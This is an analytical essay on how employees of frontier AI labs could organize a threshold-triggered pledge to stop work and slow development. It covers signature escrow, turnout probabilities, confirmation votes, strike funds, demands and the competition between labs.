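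Limiting the pledge to a narrow group makes sense if only some jobs affect the pace of research. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post about how staff would react if a lab paused its own work, thought that a pause would mostly affect a fairly small number of researchers, because the people who run servers or clean data do much the same work whatever the lab is building. So 300 signers who design and run experiments could slow a lab more than 300 from across the company.

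A narrow group leaves fewer people to ask. Excluding supervisors also removes research leads whom others might follow, although the lab could legally fire those leads for joining.

Signatures should be dated, as they are on union cards. According to the NLRB's *Revised Guidance Memorandum on Electronic Signatures to Support a Showing of Interest*, a card doesn't count toward the 30 percent if nobody can establish when the worker signed it. A promise with no date or threshold can be hard for colleagues to plan around. *Why I Left Google DeepMind (2026)*, an essay by a researcher who resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon, gives an example. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. Before Google made the deal, the researcher asked many senior people to act, and nearly all declined. According to an update from August 2026, Dean later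 left Google, honoring his pledge eight years after he signed it.

But an expiry date can make the threshold unreachable. If 80 people sign each month, nobody renews, and signatures expire after six months, the list never holds more than 480 valid signatures, so a vote that requires 525 never opens. Organizers would have to keep asking people who have already signed to renew, and an employer that knew the rule could wait for signatures to expire. Renewals do at least show whether people still support the pledge.

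The right to withdraw makes signing less frightening, but it also means the total can fall after other people have started to rely on it. Managers who hear about the drive also have until the last minute to talk people out of it. An earlier deadline for withdrawing wouldn't help much, because someone who wants to withdraw and can't will probably come to work on the day of the stoppage, when losing them does far more harm.

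### Who counts the signatures and keeps the names

In a card check, the employer supplies the staff list. Asking the lab for one would reveal the drive, and copying the internal directory could break confidentiality rules. The pledge above partly avoids this problem by using fixed numbers instead of percentages. The neutral person has to confirm that each signer works at the lab in an eligible job, but doesn't need to know exactly how many others do. But if the lab doubles its staff while the pledge circulates, 300 people may no longer be enough.

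The signature count should also include a margin above the threshold. When a union's cards barely reach 30 percent, NLRB agents tell the union to hand in any others it has, because a small change to the bargaining unit could drop its support below 30 percent. If a pledge reaches exactly 525 signatures and 10 are doubtful, it should not take effect until 10 more people sign.

In the simplest arrangement, a lawyer or another trusted outsider keeps the list. That person can look at identity documents, question anyone who seems suspicious and answer signers' questions. But signers can't check the total, and somebody could hack, pressure or subpoena whoever holds their names.

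#### An escrow that opens at a threshold

Encryption can reduce how much signers have to trust one person. Callisto, a nonprofit, designed such a system for people who have experienced sexual assault or harassment and fear being the only one to report it. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe how it works:

1. A user writes a report and identifies the accused person, for instance by phone number. The user's computer encrypts the report before sending it.
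2. The software converts the accused person's identity into a secret straight line, which is the same for everyone who names that person. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a key needed to open the reports.
3. Each user's report carries one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines in every direction pass through it.
4. When another user names the same person, the system has two points, which are enough to draw the line and find the key.
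5. Lawyers from outside Callisto can then open the reports and contact each user separately.

Rajan and colleagues say the method easily extends to larger numbers. This means replacing the line with a curve that takes 525 points to determine.

A pledge could not use the design unchanged. Its secrecy depends partly on outsiders not knowing whom users have named, since anyone who enters the same name gets the same line. Every signer of a pledge would name the same lab, so every signer's computer could work out the key. The threshold would then protect the names only as long as the lawyers and the people running the database refused to open them early. A pledge would need a key that no signer could compute, perhaps one divided among several independent organizations. *Finding Safety in Numbers (2018)* proposes a similar system, in which no minority of the key holders can identify a user but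 a majority can once enough reports match.

Encryption also doesn't stop fake signers. If 100 of the 525 signatures are fake and 60 percent of the real signers act, only 255 people stop work. A manager could add fake signatures to push the total over the threshold and find out who the real signers are. *Finding Safety in Numbers* warns that all such escrows face false entries and probing, and its design deters them by linking each entry to a real identity. Callisto decided against registering users' identities in advance, because whoever kept the register would know who was probably using the service. Instead, it relies on invitations and on lawyers' judgment in reviewing matching reports.

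| | Trusted person | Encrypted escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone read the names early? | Yes, the person holding them | Only if enough key holders cooperate |
| Does it confirm that signers work at the lab? | Yes, if the person checks documents | Not without a separate identity check |
| Can signers check the total? | No | Possibly, but the total may include fakes |
| Does it confirm that signers will stop work? | No | No |

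For a few hundred people, the best compromise is probably to have a lawyer check that each signer is employed where they say they are, then store the names in encrypted form. Attorney-client privilege may not protect what signers tell a lawyer who only counts signatures. It should protect what users tell Callisto's lawyers, because those lawyers receive reports in order to give legal advice.

### How many signatures are enough

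US labor law gives a union more rights as it collects more cards. If one union has asked for an election, NLRB rules let a rival join the ballot with a single card. With cards from 10 percent of the unit, the rival can also block an agreement on how to run the election. A pledge can also have stages, with an announcement at each one to tell signers when to prepare. For example, signers could learn at 100 signatures that the drive is serious, and at 300 they might start saving money or consult an immigration lawyer. But a long silence after the first announcement could discourage people, and each announcement gives the lab another chance to hear about the drive.

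The final threshold must allow for people who sign and then stay at work. If 500 people sign and each independently has a 60 percent chance of acting, 300 act on average, so the chance of getting at least 300 is only about even. With 525 signatures, the average is 315 and the chance of getting at least 300 is about 92 percent. The 25 extra signatures help so much because independent decisions largely offset one another, which usually keeps the total within about 22 of the average.

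Now suppose some events change every signer's chance of acting at once. On a good day, each signer has a 75 percent chance of acting. On a bad day, perhaps after the chief executive sends a threatening email or a respected colleague withdraws, each has only a 45 percent chance. If good and bad days are equally likely, the average is still 60 percent. But 525 signatures produce about 394 participants on a good day and about 236 on a bad one, and the action succeeds only half the time.

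| Signatures | Chance of at least 300 if people act independently at 60% | Chance if everyone's rate is 75% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 50% |
| 525 | 92% | 50% |
| 667 | Over 99% | 76% |
| 700 | Over 99% | 94% |

On a bad day, about 667 signatures produce an average of 300 participants, which gives only about an even chance of success. Getting the overall chance back to 92 percent takes about 695 signatures, 170 more than when people act independently.

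A lower average does much less damage. If signers decide independently and each has a 55 percent chance of following through instead of 60, the organizers need only 50 more signatures to keep a 92 percent chance of success. They can also detect a low average through practice actions and adjust for it. As the list grows, independent changes of mind matter less relative to the total, but a shock that affects everyone removes the same share of a large list as of a small one. The nursing home where 81 percent of workers signed cards and the union still lost badly may have had a shock of this kind.

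The 75 and 45 percent figures are assumptions. Unions' first-day rates were mostly higher than 60 percent, but lab staff have never stopped work together, and they talk to one another all day on the same internal channels. Organizers could therefore estimate the average rate well and still not know how low it would be on the bad day.

### Voting again, and agreeing when to stop

A confirmation vote can show whether signers are still willing to act before anyone risks a job. United Auto Workers locals also split the decision to strike into steps. Harvard's *What are the steps leading up to a strike by HGSU-UAW?* explains that after the members and the national board approve a strike, the local's elected bargaining team still decides whether to call it. A group without a board or a bargaining team can ask its signers a second time instead.

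Suppose 90 percent of those who vote yes in the confirmation vote then stop work. With 525 signatures, about 437 people would vote yes in good conditions and about 262 in bad ones, so a threshold of 350 yes votes clearly separates the two. In good conditions, about 394 people then stop work. In bad ones, the organizers quietly cancel the stoppage before anyone walks out. The vote doesn't raise the chance of success above half, but it replaces failed stoppages with cancellations, which is why the vote can open at 525 signatures instead of 700.

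If only 350 people confirm and 90 percent of them act, 315 stop work. If the rate falls to 80 percent, only 280 do, so even this threshold leaves little margin if something makes people back out between the vote and the first morning of the stoppage. The neutral person also has to remove fake signers before the vote, since they would presumably all vote yes.

The main argument against voting again is that it gives hesitant signers an easy way out and gives managers three days to respond. Some people who would have gone along with the original plan will reconsider when asked. But a signer who drops out in a private vote harms the others much less than one who stays at work after they walk out. Three days is a compromise between giving everyone time to answer and limiting the lab's time to react.

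It should also be easier to end the stoppage than to start it. If 350 people take part, at least 234 must vote each week to continue the stoppage, so 117 people who want to go back can end it for everyone. IG Metall has a similar rule for accepting settlements. Such a rule lets tired participants return together instead of one at a time, when a few early returns can lead many others to follow.

The Teamsters' old rule requiring a two-thirds vote to reject a contract shows the risk of making a dispute too easy to end. According to TDU, a reform group within the union, the rule dated from 1940 and until 1987 applied regardless of turnout. Leaders used it to impose the 2018 UPS deal, which left many members feeling betrayed. Participants in a lab stoppage could feel the same if 117 colleagues sent the other 233 back to work. Under such a rule, the lab would need to win over only about a third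 of participants to end the stoppage.

Another option is to end the stoppage automatically when fewer than 300 people are still out. That would protect the last participants from being isolated, but managers would know they could end the stoppage by persuading 51 of the original 350 to return to work.

### What a support fund could cover

Paying 300 people $2,000 a week for 12 weeks would cost $7.2 million, and that weekly amount would cover rent and food for most people even in San Francisco or London. At the auto workers' rate of $550 a week, the total would be just under $2 million. A few wealthy donors could easily provide either sum.

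It would not come close to replacing the stock lab employees could lose. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The table applies that average to the 300 participants.

| | Per person | For 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| Support at $550 a week for 12 weeks | $6,600 | $2.0 million |
| Support at $2,000 a week for 12 weeks | $24,000 | $7.2 million |
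| Stock that would vest in 12 weeks | About $346,000 | About $104 million |
| Two years of unvested stock, lost after dismissal | $3 million | $900 million |

A new hire may have much less stock than the average, while the most sought-after researchers can command packages worth a billion dollars, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. A fund could realistically help people with little savings, pay for lawyers and support workers who have to leave the country. It would do little to sway a senior researcher who stands to lose millions.

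Staff who own stock may also lose money if the pledge succeeds, because slowing a lab can reduce the value of their vested shares. A union member who wins a raise, by contrast, ends up richer. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggested that labs pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the lab stopped advancing its AI, but a strike fund can't change how labs pay. Colleagues who didn't sign would lose value on their shares too, which could make them hostile to the stoppage.

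A strike fund built from members' dues also has the advantage that everyone knows where the money came from. A rival lab would have a motive to pay for a stoppage at a competitor, so a pledge fund should publish its donors and refuse money from AI companies and their major investors. Refusing this money may shrink the fund, since many rich people interested in AI have invested in a lab.

### What the signers would be asking for

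A union strikes for a contract, and both sides know roughly what an agreement would look like, but staff at different AI labs want different things. The DeepMind organizers mainly object to military uses, but one of them told Steinhorn that people in the United States seem more worried about AI's risk to humanity than about defense contracts. The organizer also said that some Anthropic employees who support organizing are motivated by concern about corporate governance that would centralize power.

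Even people who sign the same statement may disagree about a stoppage. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the people behind "Pacing the Frontier," said that they were concerned about how AI was advancing but did not want a pause, only the ability to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A vague pledge might attract more of them, but participants could then disagree about whether they had won. A specific demand, such as an outside safety review before the next training run, would attract fewer people but give them something definite to decide in the weekly vote. A demand about the signers' own jobs would also improve their chances of legal protection.

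Nobody at the lab has to negotiate with the signers, and it may be unclear who could agree to their demand. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and employees will get a class of stock that can vote on only a few matters. Staff there would probably have to persuade the founders, the trustees or both. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that a union might restore staff leverage by winning a seat in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on the board of Google's parent company. A 12-week stoppage would not win staff such a seat unless the signers asked for one and chose people to negotiate for it.

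The signers could instead treat the delay as the goal, as *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* largely does. They would then need no agreement with the lab, and the stoppage would end on schedule. But the lab could do nothing to shorten it, so it would have a strong reason to spend the 12 weeks finding ways to manage without the signers.

Most of the benefit of a successful stoppage would go to people outside the lab, and the researchers wouldn't get a raise. A researcher who would lose $346,000 in stock whether or not the stoppage succeeds, and who puts the chance of success at 80 percent, would have to value success at more than about $430,000 to justify taking part. Some researchers may value it that highly, particularly if they think their own families are in danger, and some have already resigned on principle. But they are probably a smaller group than those who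 would strike for better pay, so organizers shouldn't assume that 60 percent of signers will act just because union members do.

### Whether a stoppage still costs a lab much

A strike at a car plant stops the company from making cars, but a lab whose researchers stop work can keep selling access to its existing models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. Losing 300 researchers for twelve weeks would not threaten its ability to pay its bills, at least at first.

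A delay hurts a lab by letting its rivals get ahead. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent over those three months, after a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. That is still extraordinary growth, but the slowdown suggests that customers notice quickly when a lab's models fall behind. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop," meaning to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A lab that believes this can't regard a 12-week delay as minor.

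The researchers are also hard to replace for now. DeepMind's human resources team worries about people leaving, and employees told Steinhorn that the technology changes so fast that a model may be out of date by the time a new hire has learned to work on it.

The same plan to automate research will reduce this leverage if it succeeds. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. Lovely argued in May that once AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. Some people thought this could happen in 2026. Lovely expected it to take longer, but he advised lab workers to use their leverage while they had it.

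Suppose the lab with 1,000 technical staff needs 900 of them to work at full speed. If 300 stop, it is 200 short. If automation reduces the number it needs to 600, the 700 who remain are enough and the stoppage has almost no effect. More than 400 people would then have to stop to leave the lab short. The threshold of 300 can therefore become too low even if no one leaves the lab or changes their mind, and the six-month renewal is a natural time to reconsider it.

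Automation could also give some people more leverage for a while. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments but a few dozen people still decide which results to trust, progress may depend on them, and a pledge with far fewer signers could slow the lab. But the lab could more easily buy off a few dozen people, or decide to do without their judgment.

In late 2026, a stoppage by 300 of 1,000 researchers would probably still hurt a leading lab, especially just before a major training run or release, though the labs are spending heavily to be able to withstand one.

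### Whether a stoppage would help less cautious labs

People who sign a pledge to slow down are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. If cautious people tend to choose cautious labs, those labs will have the most signers and lose the most work, while less cautious labs catch up. Experts told Nolan that a lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. This risk is the same whether managers or staff cause the slowdown.

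When one company turns down military work, others readily step in. Palantir took over Project Maven after Google let its contract lapse following staff protests, according to Lovely. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Google staff objected to the 2026 Pentagon deal, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Google could argue that refusing would achieve little and put it at risk. Anthropic did refuse, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk and told defense contractors to stop using its products.

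Participants could make this worse by taking jobs at rival labs, where their inside knowledge would be valuable. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* raises the same risk for pauses that companies choose themselves. A pledge could ask signers not to do similar work elsewhere for the 12 weeks, though that would be a lot to ask of someone the lab had just fired.

The 2026 pledge to pause requires signatures at every leading lab, which addresses much of the worry about rivals. The 1,200 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that employees of competing labs can agree on a text, although signing it required far less of them than the pledge would.

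A threshold at every lab is still based on how many people sign, rather than how many stop work. If each lab has 525 signers and an independent 92 percent chance that at least 300 of them act, the chance that every lab reaches 300 is 78 percent with three labs and 56 percent with seven. Each lab would need its own confirmation vote, and the stoppage should begin only if all the votes pass. Participants would also need a right to return to work early if turnout at another lab fell short.

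But the pledge doesn't have to cover every lab. A reader of *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* estimated that the next labs trail the leaders by two to five months. If so, a 12-week stoppage at only the leading labs would let the closest followers catch up and perhaps move slightly ahead, but a lab five months behind would still be behind. A short stoppage can therefore include fewer labs than a long one, as long as organizers check the gaps again just before it starts.

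Even with a cross-lab threshold, the least worried staff at each lab would spend the 12 weeks running experiments and deciding what to release, with fewer skeptical colleagues to object. Allowing signers to continue safety work at the lab would reduce this problem, but US law gives little protection to employees who refuse only some of their tasks. It would be safer to exclude the people who monitor models for dangerous behavior from the eligible group and ask them to stay at work.
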